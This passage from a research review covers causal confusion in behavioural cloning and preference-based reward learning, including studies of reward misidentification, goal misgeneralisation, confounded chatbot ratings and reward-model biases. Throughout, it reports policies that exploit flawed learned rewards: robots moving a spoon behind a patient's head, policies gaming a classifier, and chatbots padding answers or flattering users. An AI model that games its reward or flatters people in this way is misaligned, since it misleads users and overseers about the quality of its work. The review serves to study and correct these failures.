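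The objection holds for the brake light as long as the recordings include enough moments when the driver starts or stops braking. It doesn't apply when the expert knows something the policy cannot observe. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simple game in which one of five levers is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The policy isn't told which, but after each pull it receives a signal, sometimes false, about whether the lever was correct.

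Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and 30% of the signals are false. In the recordings, a pull of lever 3 is strong evidence that lever 3 is correct, because the expert chose it. Now suppose a cloned policy pulls lever 3 at random and reads its own pull the same way. It becomes 90% confident in lever 3, and a negative signal reduces this only to 79%. The policy will probably pull lever 3 again and count that pull as further evidence, so its confidence rises to 98% even after a second negative signal. Its confidence keeps growing with each repetition, although every signal has been negative.

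The correct calculation treats the policy's own pull as an intervention, do(lever 3). A random pull carries no information about which lever is correct, so confidence starts at 20% and the first negative signal lowers it to about 10%. In simulations by Swamy and colleagues, cloned policies in some versions of the game kept repeating their first choice and were right one time in five, even after 2,000 pulls. Policies trained on their own behaviour matched the expert in every version with informative signals.

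### Copying in newer robots

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) describes a recent case of the same problem in a policy for flying a drone through simulated forests. The policy had learned from about 5.5 million frames of expert flight and predicted the expert's velocity commands with a median error of 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 of its missions. To find out why, Lee swapped single inputs between frames and found that the policy hardly used the camera. Replacing the camera image or the destination changed the policy's command by 0.01 metres per second, while replacing its own last command changed it by 0.85.

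Withholding the last command didn't fix this, because the policy copied the drone's measured velocity instead. Training with DAgger raised the success rate to 21%, but further rounds didn't improve it, and the policies still copied their last command on expert frames. A separate safety layer that keeps a record of nearby obstacles and overrides dangerous commands helped most, raising success to 52% without changing what the policy had learned.

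Other recent results suggest that copying depends on the type of policy. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found it in older policies that output a single best guess. But the actions of diffusion policies, which produce them by gradually removing noise from random numbers, depended too little on earlier actions, far less than the expert's did. Training these policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones improved their performance.

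Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found that a long history often does no harm, given enough demonstrations and a suitable network. This fits the view of Spencer and colleagues, although Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies. Lee's 5.5 million frames don't contradict that view either. The number of frames probably matters less than the number of moments when repeating the previous action would be a bad prediction, and steady flight contains few of those.

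Another approach is to ask the expert for more than actions. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played Atari games or drove a simulated car, and trained the policy's visual network to respond most strongly to the same places. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), teachers put markers on the objects that matter and explain in words what they are doing. A robot that has always seen a coffee cup beside a bowl can then learn to reach for the cup wherever the bowl is. Both methods beat cloning from actions alone. They work by adding the teacher's causal knowledge, much as regret labels would have done for the server.

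### From copied actions to learned rewards

Rewards learned from preferences can suffer from the same confusion. The first systematic study was *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022). Its causal diagram amounts to three statements:

- true reward ← causal features of the behaviour
- preference ← true rewards of the two behaviours, and noise in the person's choice
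- learned reward ← causal features and nuisance features

Nuisance features do not affect the true reward but may vary with the features that do, either because the two share a cause or because of how the researchers collected the data. In a second version of the diagram, the learner cannot see some of the causal features.

"Causal" here refers to what earns approval, not to who caused an outcome. In one of the tasks, a robot feeds a patient, and it would lose the same amount of reward for food on the floor whether it spilled the food itself or the patient knocked the spoon.

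Tien and colleagues used three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. For each task the researchers recorded 324 runs of a well-trained policy, replacing anything from none to all of its actions with random ones. They paired every run with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons. A program labelled each pair by the true reward, so the labels contained no human error or bias.

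They then trained a reward model on the labels and a policy on the reward model. They also trained a second policy on the true reward to show what was achievable.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

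The researchers call this reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but produces bad behaviour when a policy maximises it. The reward models had only two small hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, so the success rates don't indicate how often a chatbot's far larger reward model would fail. But the results do show that accuracy on held-out comparisons can't rule out such a failure.

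The test comparisons came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training comparisons. Training a policy on the learned reward changes that mixture for the worse. A cloned policy reaches unfamiliar situations by accident, whereas maximising a learned reward steers the policy towards any that the reward model scores too highly.

### Behind the patient's head

The feeding robot shows how this happens. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the patient's mouth, with −10 in front of the face, 0 at the mouth, and +10 behind it. The true reward falls with distance from the mouth, so this part of it behaves like −|d|. The reward model learned something closer to d. The two are identical until the spoon passes the mouth, so a spoon 10 centimetres in front scores −10 under both. A spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth still scores −10 under the true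 reward, but +10 under the learned one.

In nearly all the recorded runs, the robot approached the patient from the front, so the comparisons gave little reason to prefer one formula over the other. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

The model used the spoon's position, which is a real cause of the reward, but learned the wrong relation between the two outside the range of the data. A method that only sorted inputs into causes and correlates would have missed this error, and removing the non-causal inputs from this task did not help.

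### The reward model preferred the failed policy

A policy can also fail because the learning algorithm did not find the highest-scoring behaviour. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues checked how the learned reward scored the two policies.

| Task | Learned score of the policy trained on it | Learned score of the policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 |
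| Itch Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward ranked the failed policy above the successful one, so the algorithm was not at fault. If it had been, the successful policy would have had the higher score, and better optimisation would have led towards it. A stronger algorithm could only have raised the failed policy's score, which was already too high.

A fourth task, HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal has to run, gave the opposite result. The policy trained on the largest set of comparisons also did badly, but the learned reward gave it a score of 191 and gave the policy trained on the true reward 816. The reward model scored the better behaviour higher, but the algorithm failed to reach that behaviour. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input, yet the model still misidentified the reward when trained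 on only 780 comparisons. More data solved this problem in HalfCheetah but not in the three main tasks.

### Distractors, noisy labels and hidden causes

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and their speeds. High speeds went with slightly higher rewards in the recorded runs, so the model gave speed a small positive weight, which hardly affected its accuracy on ordinary runs. The arm trained on this model folded up and spun so much faster than anything in the data that speed dominated the predicted reward despite its small weight. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of these extra inputs the researchers removed.

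Errors in the labels made the problem worse. Tien and colleagues simulated people who sometimes choose the worse run, who give later events more weight, who skip pairs in which both runs are bad, or who mislabel 10% of pairs at random. Test accuracy stayed high but the policies got worse, even in the first case, where less than 3% of the labels were wrong. One reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

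Hidden causes lowered performance the most. When the reward model's inputs left out what happened to the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth without keeping any food on it. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had full information. A policy that also lacked information about the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time. The robot therefore needed that information to learn the task from preferences, even though it could perform the task without it.

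Several obvious remedies failed. Larger networks did not reliably help. One matched the true reward better than a smaller network did on the training data, but worse in the situations the policy reached. The researchers also tried a penalty for moving away from the training data, similar in purpose to the one developers use for chatbots. Unlike the chatbot penalty, this one used a separate classifier to estimate the distance. Performance fell further, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the classifier's errors as well. In a preliminary test, 50 rounds of new comparisons that included the policy's latest behaviour did not solve the problem either.

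### Later tests and partial repairs

Later studies have reproduced the effect in simpler settings, where the cause is easier to see. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid games with misleading features. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal, calm water coincides with success, so a reward model may learn to give high reward to calm water anywhere.

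Their fix keeps the same recordings but chooses which runs to show people. It selects the run whose ranking would most reduce the model's uncertainty, adds it to a single ordered list, and derives comparisons with every other run in the list. In a version of the game with lava, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7, and the standard deviation fell from 12.8 to 2.0 because training less often ended with the wrong goal altogether. The statistical support is modest, with only five training runs per method, and every method did badly in one of the six games.

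Choosing better comparisons can't help if all of them contain the same coincidence. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that was supposed to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. The reward model was right in 98% of new comparisons, but when the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%. The coincidence doesn't always cause confusion, since accuracy after the swap was 98.7% when the task was to push the cube instead. But when the model worked from images, accuracy on the picking-up task fell to 17%, which means it usually favoured the smaller cube.

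Hwang and colleagues added a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method represents a behaviour as a list of numbers and splits it into a part that matches the wording of the reason and a remainder. Training requires the matching part to explain the choice and the remainder to contribute equally to the scores of both behaviours. They trained on two tasks at once, with opposite colours for the larger cube. After the colours were swapped, accuracy on the picking-up task was 60% without reasons, 82% with them, and 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason. A program wrote both the preferences and the reasons, so the experiment did not test how well the method handles the vaguer or mistaken reasons that people might give.

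Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model was trained to pick the odd one out among five foods when the other four always belonged to one category, such as fruit. It apparently learned to favor anything that was not fruit, and it often did no better than guessing when the category changed. In reward models for chatbots, the suspected correlates include length and style (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, 2026).

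### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Repairing the reward model may still not be enough. In the video game CoinRun, which Chen and colleagues cite, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always on the right, and agents can learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, even though the reward is correct throughout. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: a policy stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

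*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces part of the problem to averaging. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 1% of the training levels. A policy that always runs to the right may get no reward in those levels, but it loses at most 1% of the achievable reward on average, so training that gets close to the best average may still produce it. Minimax regret training instead aims to minimise the policy's largest regret in any level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises maximum regret. In grid games, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they didn't always find a minimax policy. Neither kind of training can distinguish the two goals if the coin is on the right in every level.

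## When preference data can separate causes from correlates

Chatbot developers can try to avoid such coincidences because they choose what raters see. They can sample two responses to the same prompt from a language model and ask a person to pick one. This resembles an experiment on the rater, and it is the best reason to think that ordinary fitting might learn causes.

Such a comparison avoids the confounding in the server log, where each action occurred with a different mix of faults. Both responses answer the same prompt, so a hard question can't make one look worse than the other. A random number generator produces the variation between them, regardless of who will read them. If the developer also shuffles their order on the screen, only the difference between the two texts can explain why people choose one more often.

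Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, proposed treating texts as causes of readers' numerical ratings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later applied the idea to comparisons and listed the assumptions under which it works.

### Three assumptions and a short proof

The prompt x and the responses y and y′ are the treatment. The label L is 1 if the rater chooses y and 0 if the rater chooses y′. For every possible prompt and pair of responses, each rater has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′), which is the label they would give if they saw those texts. A developer observes only the potential outcomes for texts the rater actually saw.

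The causal quantity is E[L(x; y, y′)], the share of people who would choose y if everyone saw these texts. The data supply E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′], the share who chose y among those who did see them. The two are equal under three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** the label a rater gives is their potential outcome for the texts they saw, so L = L(X; Y, Y′).
- **Unconfoundedness:** which texts a rater sees is independent of their potential outcomes.
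- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

The proof takes two steps:

- E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(x; y, y′) | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′], by unconfoundedness
- E[L(x; y, y′) | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′], by consistency

The first step holds because the people who saw these texts are no different, on average, from everyone else. Positivity guarantees that some people saw them. The second step replaces those people's potential outcomes with the labels they gave.

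Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share also determines the difference between the two scores. So if the assumptions hold, a reward model with enough data and a flexible enough network will learn the true effect of each response on approval, even though its training includes no explicit notion of cause.

### When the texts don't settle the label

Consistency fails in practice when a label depends on something other than the texts. This may happen on compar:IA, the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, where response time is among the things that may sway votes (*compar:IA*, 2026). If voters favor a model for its speed and it also writes short answers, a reward model that sees only the text will learn to reward shortness.

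Raters also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for repeated items in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbots. One person had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Random variation would make averages less precise without biasing them, but in a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of raters gave ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These were ratings of single items, and people may be more consistent when choosing between two concrete answers.

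### When users write their own prompts

Unconfoundedness concerns who sees which texts. This assumption is plausible if a developer assigns prompts to raters at random, but in many datasets people judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. The medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics and also like detailed, technical answers.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts. Niche questions make up 90% of experts' questions and 10% of other users' questions. Whatever the question, 80% of experts and 30% of other users prefer an answer with jargon to a plain one. These invented figures give the following results.

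| Question | Share asked by experts | Jargon preferred in the data | Jargon preferred if everyone judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Everyday | 10% | 35% | 55% |

A reward model fitted to these data will favour jargon for niche questions and plain language for everyday ones, even though the topic only indicates who is asking and has no effect on anyone's preference. As long as the same people keep asking the same questions, a chatbot that follows this reward model gives users the style they prefer 70% of the time, compared with 55% for one that always uses jargon. But if a hospital offers the chatbot to patients, who ask niche questions about their own illnesses, it will answer in jargon when 70% of them would prefer plain language.

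Assigning prompts at random would remove the confounding, but the resulting figure of 55% would describe neither group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend estimating the effect separately for each kind of user, which here gives 80% and 30%. The assumptions then have to hold only within each group, but the developer has to know each user's group, and each group has to see every kind of text.

One of their case studies uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic that has this structure. Some of its raters wanted help and wrote ordinary requests, while others tried to provoke harmful answers, so a rater's purpose influenced both the prompt and the judgement. They also ran experiments on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a language model. In the experiments on these two datasets, ordinary reward models generalised poorly when the data violated the assumptions, and models designed around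 the causal structure were more robust.

Confounding is worse if users also choose which model answers them. Someone who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate it highly. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows how a small randomised trial can solve this problem. The trial assigns models to users at random, which shows how people rate a given output when they haven't chosen its source. The developer then reruns each model on stored prompts to see what outputs it produces. A model's value for a prompt is the average trial rating of the outputs it would give. The proof that this method works doesn't use the usage log, however large it is, although the log can make the estimates more precise. The proof assumes that hidden traits of the user don't influence the output once the prompt is known. This assumption fails in long conversations where the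 user steers the model.

The confounded log sometimes worked about as well as the trial. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on 48 news articles summarised by 20 models. A language model scored the summaries, and simulated users chose among the models. They measured how far the recommended summary fell short of the best one on a scale from 0 to 1. When four types of user differed only mildly in what they valued, the average shortfall was 0.013 for a method that used only the log and 0.015 for one that used only the trial. When each type instead cared almost entirely about its favourite quality and accepted only very high scores, the shortfall rose to 0.048 with the log and 0.038 with the trial. This fits the example of the experts, in which confounding matters because the groups want different things.

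### Features that always occur together

Positivity is unworkable if taken literally. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. A language model gives each of them some probability, so the assumption may hold formally, but nearly all of them will never appear. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, add that knowing the effect of one exact text would be of little use. A teacher who wants more students to enrol needs to know which features of a course description attract them, because courses can't all have the same description.

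Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that texts influence approval only through a limited number of latent features, which are unlabelled properties that could in principle be extracted from the text. These include features of the prompt, such as its topic or type of task, and features of the response, such as its tone, length or correctness. Positivity then has to hold only for combinations of features. A reward model can predict the choice between two texts that nobody has read by averaging over choices between other texts with the same features.

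The features of the prompt matter even though both responses share them. Suppose conciseness runs from 0 to 1, and a response loses points according to its squared distance from an ideal of 0.8 for a summary or 0.3 for a story. A response with conciseness 0.7 then beats one with 0.4 for a summary but loses to it for a story. If the data didn't record the type of task, the two results would cancel out, and conciseness would seem to have no effect.

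Latent features solve the problem of unseen texts, but they don't help when two features always vary together. Suppose that in every comparison one answer is complete and 300 words long, the other is incomplete and 100 words long, and people choose the complete one 88% of the time. The complete answer must score 2 points higher. Completeness could be worth 2 points and length nothing, or each could be worth 1, or length could be worth 2 and completeness nothing. All of these fit the data perfectly, and a million more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. The difference appears only when a policy learns to pad its answers, which is easier than making them complete.

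If one feature sometimes varies without the other, more data does help. Suppose 1% of comparisons are between a padded answer and a short one that are equally incomplete. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons would include 100 of these, enough to estimate the effect of length on people's choices to within about 10 percentage points. A dataset of 1,000 would include only 10, and the margin of error would be about 30 points. As in the robot tasks, a mistake about length would barely affect test accuracy.

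Real preference data have gaps of this kind. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses selected to express different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Among sets of four responses drawn in the usual way, only 15% contained at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that emphasised economic and physical security. Someone who would like a religious answer to a message about grief can't show this by choosing among four secular ones.

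To fix this, the researchers asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", and the two figures rose to 60% and 53%. Four common training methods were then much more successful at steering a model towards any of these values. Varied responses from a single model worked better than ordinary responses from all 21 models.

Developers must also find the latent features before they can check whether the features separate. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) warned in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* that estimating the features from the same texts used to estimate their effects can introduce errors. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) describes one danger. To isolate the effect of a polite tone, a researcher might represent each text as a list of numbers and use those numbers to find polite and impolite texts that are otherwise similar. If the numbers also reveal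 whether a text is polite, no polite text will have an impolite counterpart with the same numbers, so the researcher can't make the comparison.

### New comparisons as interventions

A developer can also create the missing combinations. In the example of the complete and incomplete answers, it is enough to pad a short, incomplete answer to 300 words and ask people to choose between the two versions. If they split evenly, length adds no points. If 73% choose the padded version, length adds 1 point and completeness adds the other 1. Editing the answer sets its length from outside, much as do(escalate) sets the operator's action. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data through such targeted interventions instead of relying on whatever pairs a model produces.

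Comparing the current policy's own responses has a similar effect, even if nobody knows in advance which features to separate. If the reward model overvalues length, the policy will learn to pad. Its next responses will include long answers that are incomplete, and raters who see them beside better ones will reject them. Training has broken the correlation between length and completeness, so the new labels show which one people wanted. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) analyses this advantage in terms of coverage, which is how well the data represent the responses a policy might give.

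Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much it helps to collect preferences repeatedly. They trained a small language model for four rounds, each time collecting preferences between the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. A much larger reward model stood in for the human raters and also judged the results. After one round, policies that had moved far from the starting model scored worse with the larger model, while the learned reward model still scored them too highly. After four rounds, this collapse no longer occurred. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some of the gap between the two reward models' scores remained.

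Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only those from the latest round, perhaps simply because there were more of them. Restarting the policy from the original model each time was safer than continuing from the previous round, since policies that had learned to exploit the reward model often failed to recover. Tien and colleagues' robots still failed after 50 rounds of new comparisons, which suggests that repetition alone doesn't reliably fix the problem.

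Collecting more comparisons doesn't always separate a cause from its correlates. If all of the policy's complete answers are long and all its incomplete ones are short, new samples will follow the same pattern and can't show which feature raters prefer. Edits can separate the two only if they change nothing else, but padding an answer may also make it tedious. Wibisono and Wang try to limit this problem by keeping a text's content fixed and varying only its style.

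Experiments also can't remove an influence that is real but unwanted. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm, but rated a differently worded request with much the same meaning 0. If wording regularly has such effects, a perfect experiment will confirm that it causes approval or disapproval, and a reward model that has learned this is causally correct. The developer has to make a separate value judgment about whether people should judge by wording, length or emojis.

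A developer who asks raters for their reasons may learn that they wanted a clear answer, but not what made an answer seem clear. Robot experiments by Hwang and colleagues showed that correct reasons can help, but a program had supplied those reasons. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what PRISM's human raters said they valued with what they rewarded. Their stated priorities matched the qualities they perceived in responses, but on average had almost no relation to the measurable text features meant to represent those qualities. Length was an exception, since raters' requests about it did predict how much weight they gave it.

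### Learning to experiment by watching

Another reply to the claim that passive data teach only correlations is that a system might learn from such data how to find causes, and then find them for itself. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, using an artificial world of five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The agent learned from recordings of the expert by behavioural cloning, and never acted during training.

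In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The agent then acted in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the new connection and earned close to the best possible reward. An agent that had only memorised which variables matter would have ignored D. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched rules based on correlations. In a larger version, the agent also learned to experiment only on the variables that a cue marked as relevant, including combinations it had never seen in training.

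Explanations helped when the data were completely confounded. In one task, the correct object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents couldn't tell from its appearance which of the three mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations such as "this object is uniquely square" later chose by shape when the unusual colour, shape and texture no longer belonged to the same object. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model trained only to predict text, could extend a strategy from four examples to a type of feature that had never determined the correct answer in those examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

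These results show that a passively trained system can use causal knowledge, but not that it can extract causes from confounded preferences. The recordings contained the results of the expert's interventions, and the agent could run its own experiments during the test. Lampinen and colleagues stress both conditions, and a follow-up experiment confirmed that observation alone during the test was not enough. An ordinary reward model doesn't reliably meet either condition. Its data may not include the comparisons needed to separate two features, and it can't obtain a new judgment of an edited version when it scores a response.

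The language model from which developers build a reward model may still have learned a lot about experiments from scientific papers and accounts of people fixing software. It might correctly predict that people value completeness more than length. But training favours any prediction that fits the choices in the data, so this knowledge affects the scores only if it happens to shape how the model generalises. It would be better to use the model to propose edited comparisons for people to judge next, so that the answers come from a real experiment.

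### Approval is the only outcome in the proof

Suppose patients compare two answers to a question about chest pain. One is reassuring and the other urges them to see a doctor, and 70% choose the reassuring one. If the three assumptions hold, this figure measures the true effect of the texts on approval, but it doesn't show which answer leads to better health.

Each patient who made these comparisons read both answers, which makes the comparison a fair test of approval but means nobody can attribute the patient's later health to either one. Following up these patients therefore wouldn't show how each answer affected health. To measure that, the developer would have to give each patient only one of the two answers, chosen at random, and record their later health.

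## Reward models built to ignore correlates

Developers often can't collect new comparisons and have to use data in which length, tone and quality vary together. Many researchers have tried to change how a reward model learns from such data so that its scores don't depend on features that merely accompany good answers. Researchers have targeted length and flattery for years, but current reward models still respond to both, and not always in the expected direction.

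### What current reward models respond to

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, the older DeBERTa and four newer ones that rank at or near the top of a standard benchmark. To test the effect of length, they collected a correct and an incorrect answer to each of many school maths problems, both about 180 words long, and had a language model pad the correct one to about 480 words. A reward model that responds only to correctness should choose the correct answer equally often with and without the padding. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several of the newer models did the opposite, choosing the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and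 apparently overcorrected.

To test flattery, the researchers kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. Ideally, a reward model would always favour agreeing with a correct suggestion and never with a wrong one.

| Reward model | Favours agreeing when the user is wrong | Favours agreeing when the user is right |
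|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

Expressions of doubt also affected the scores. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Scores also correlated with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

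A model's preference for some feature is a mistake only if people don't share it, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. For each of five features, they took 100 questions, produced two versions of an answer to each that differed mainly in that feature, and asked three people which version they preferred. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models disagreed more than half the time about jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time about lists, which people liked too. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

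### Rewriting an answer twice

Such comparisons depend on changing only one feature of a text, but a language model asked to do this tends to change others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures a feature's average effect on the score by having the model rewrite each text twice, so that the other changes cancel out.

To test their method on a case with a known answer, they took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. A review's first letter shouldn't affect its score, but typos lower it. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it began with the other kind of letter, and afterwards to change it back. Two of the reviews received these scores:

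| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Begins with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

There are three ways to estimate the effect of beginning with a vowel:

- **Plain comparison:** the original with a vowel minus the original without one is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.
- **One rewrite:** comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0.
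- **Two rewrites:** comparing the first rewrite with the second gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05.

The plain comparison attributes the effect of the typos to the vowel. A single rewrite doesn't solve this, because GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked. In the other review, it changed "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite kept both changes, so they cancel out when the two rewrites are compared. Across the whole dataset, the plain and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

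The proof that RATE works assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. The first assumption is harder to believe when the feature is length, because a model may add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and remove them when asked to shorten it.

When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than in plain comparisons of long and short answers. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, because long answers in ordinary data are often better in other ways. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem by holding correctness fixed, but they rewrote each answer only once, so other changes made during padding may explain part of their result. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite.

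### Adding answers to other questions

RATE only measures a reward model's dependence on a feature. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to remove such dependence. They noticed that both answers in an ordinary comparison respond to the same prompt, so a reward model can predict many choices without using the prompt. In their data, the longer answer was chosen about 60% of the time.

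Their remedy adds answers written for other prompts and labels the new pairs by rule:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original human choice stands.
- If only one belongs to it, that answer wins.
- If neither does, the result is a tie.

Liu and colleagues trained a reward model that reads a prompt with two answers and predicts which is better, using the usual loss for such predictions. They started with 700,000 comparisons and added only new pairs on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 20 percentage points, which brought the total to 2.4 million. With the added pairs, a long answer with bold type loses to a plain one if the long one answers the wrong question.

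Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose most on difficult conversations, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning problems, from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers also trained chatbots on preferences labelled by each reward model. Average answer length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and the win rate against GPT-4 on a test that corrects for length rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. A rival method, ODIN, had a win rate of 48.3% on that test. ODIN trains a reward model with one output for quality and another for length, then discards the length output. It scored slightly higher than RRM on another test of conversation, 8.39 out of 10 against 8.31.

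Liu and colleagues argue that the added pairs remove any causal link between the label and features that don't depend on the prompt. But a reward model could fit all the added labels and still favour length. Suppose it gives 0 points to every irrelevant answer, and 10 points plus a bonus for length to every relevant one. Relevant answers then score higher than irrelevant ones, and two irrelevant answers tie, but the longer of two relevant answers still scores higher. The shorter answers in the experiment suggest that training doesn't usually produce such a model, though the labels allow it.

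### Making scores independent of a named feature

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stricter requirement called counterfactual invariance, which means that a response's score would stay the same if the nuisance feature were different. Checking this directly would require edited versions of every response. The researchers instead enforce statistical independence between the scores and the feature, a condition they derive from counterfactual invariance.

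For length, they sort responses into bins, from short to long, and train the reward model to minimise

usual preference loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of numbers differ in their whole distribution, and λ is the weight of the penalty. One version of the method compares all responses. A conditional version compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

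In their test of flattery, the user suggests an answer but expresses doubt about it. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response 80% of the time and to the rejected response the other 20%. They then trained a policy on each reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of questions. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional version reduced it to 19.8%.

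However, the user's suggestion was always correct in the researchers' template, so the phrase was true. The penalty suppressed it because the researchers had classified it as a nuisance. A developer who wanted the chatbot to confirm correct answers would have to classify the phrase differently.

Which version did better also depended on the task. In the restaurant review task, every positive training example mentioned food, and both versions raised accuracy on reviews mentioning food from 67% to at least 97%. On film reviews mentioning music, the main version raised accuracy from 74% to 88%, but the conditional version lowered it to 56%.

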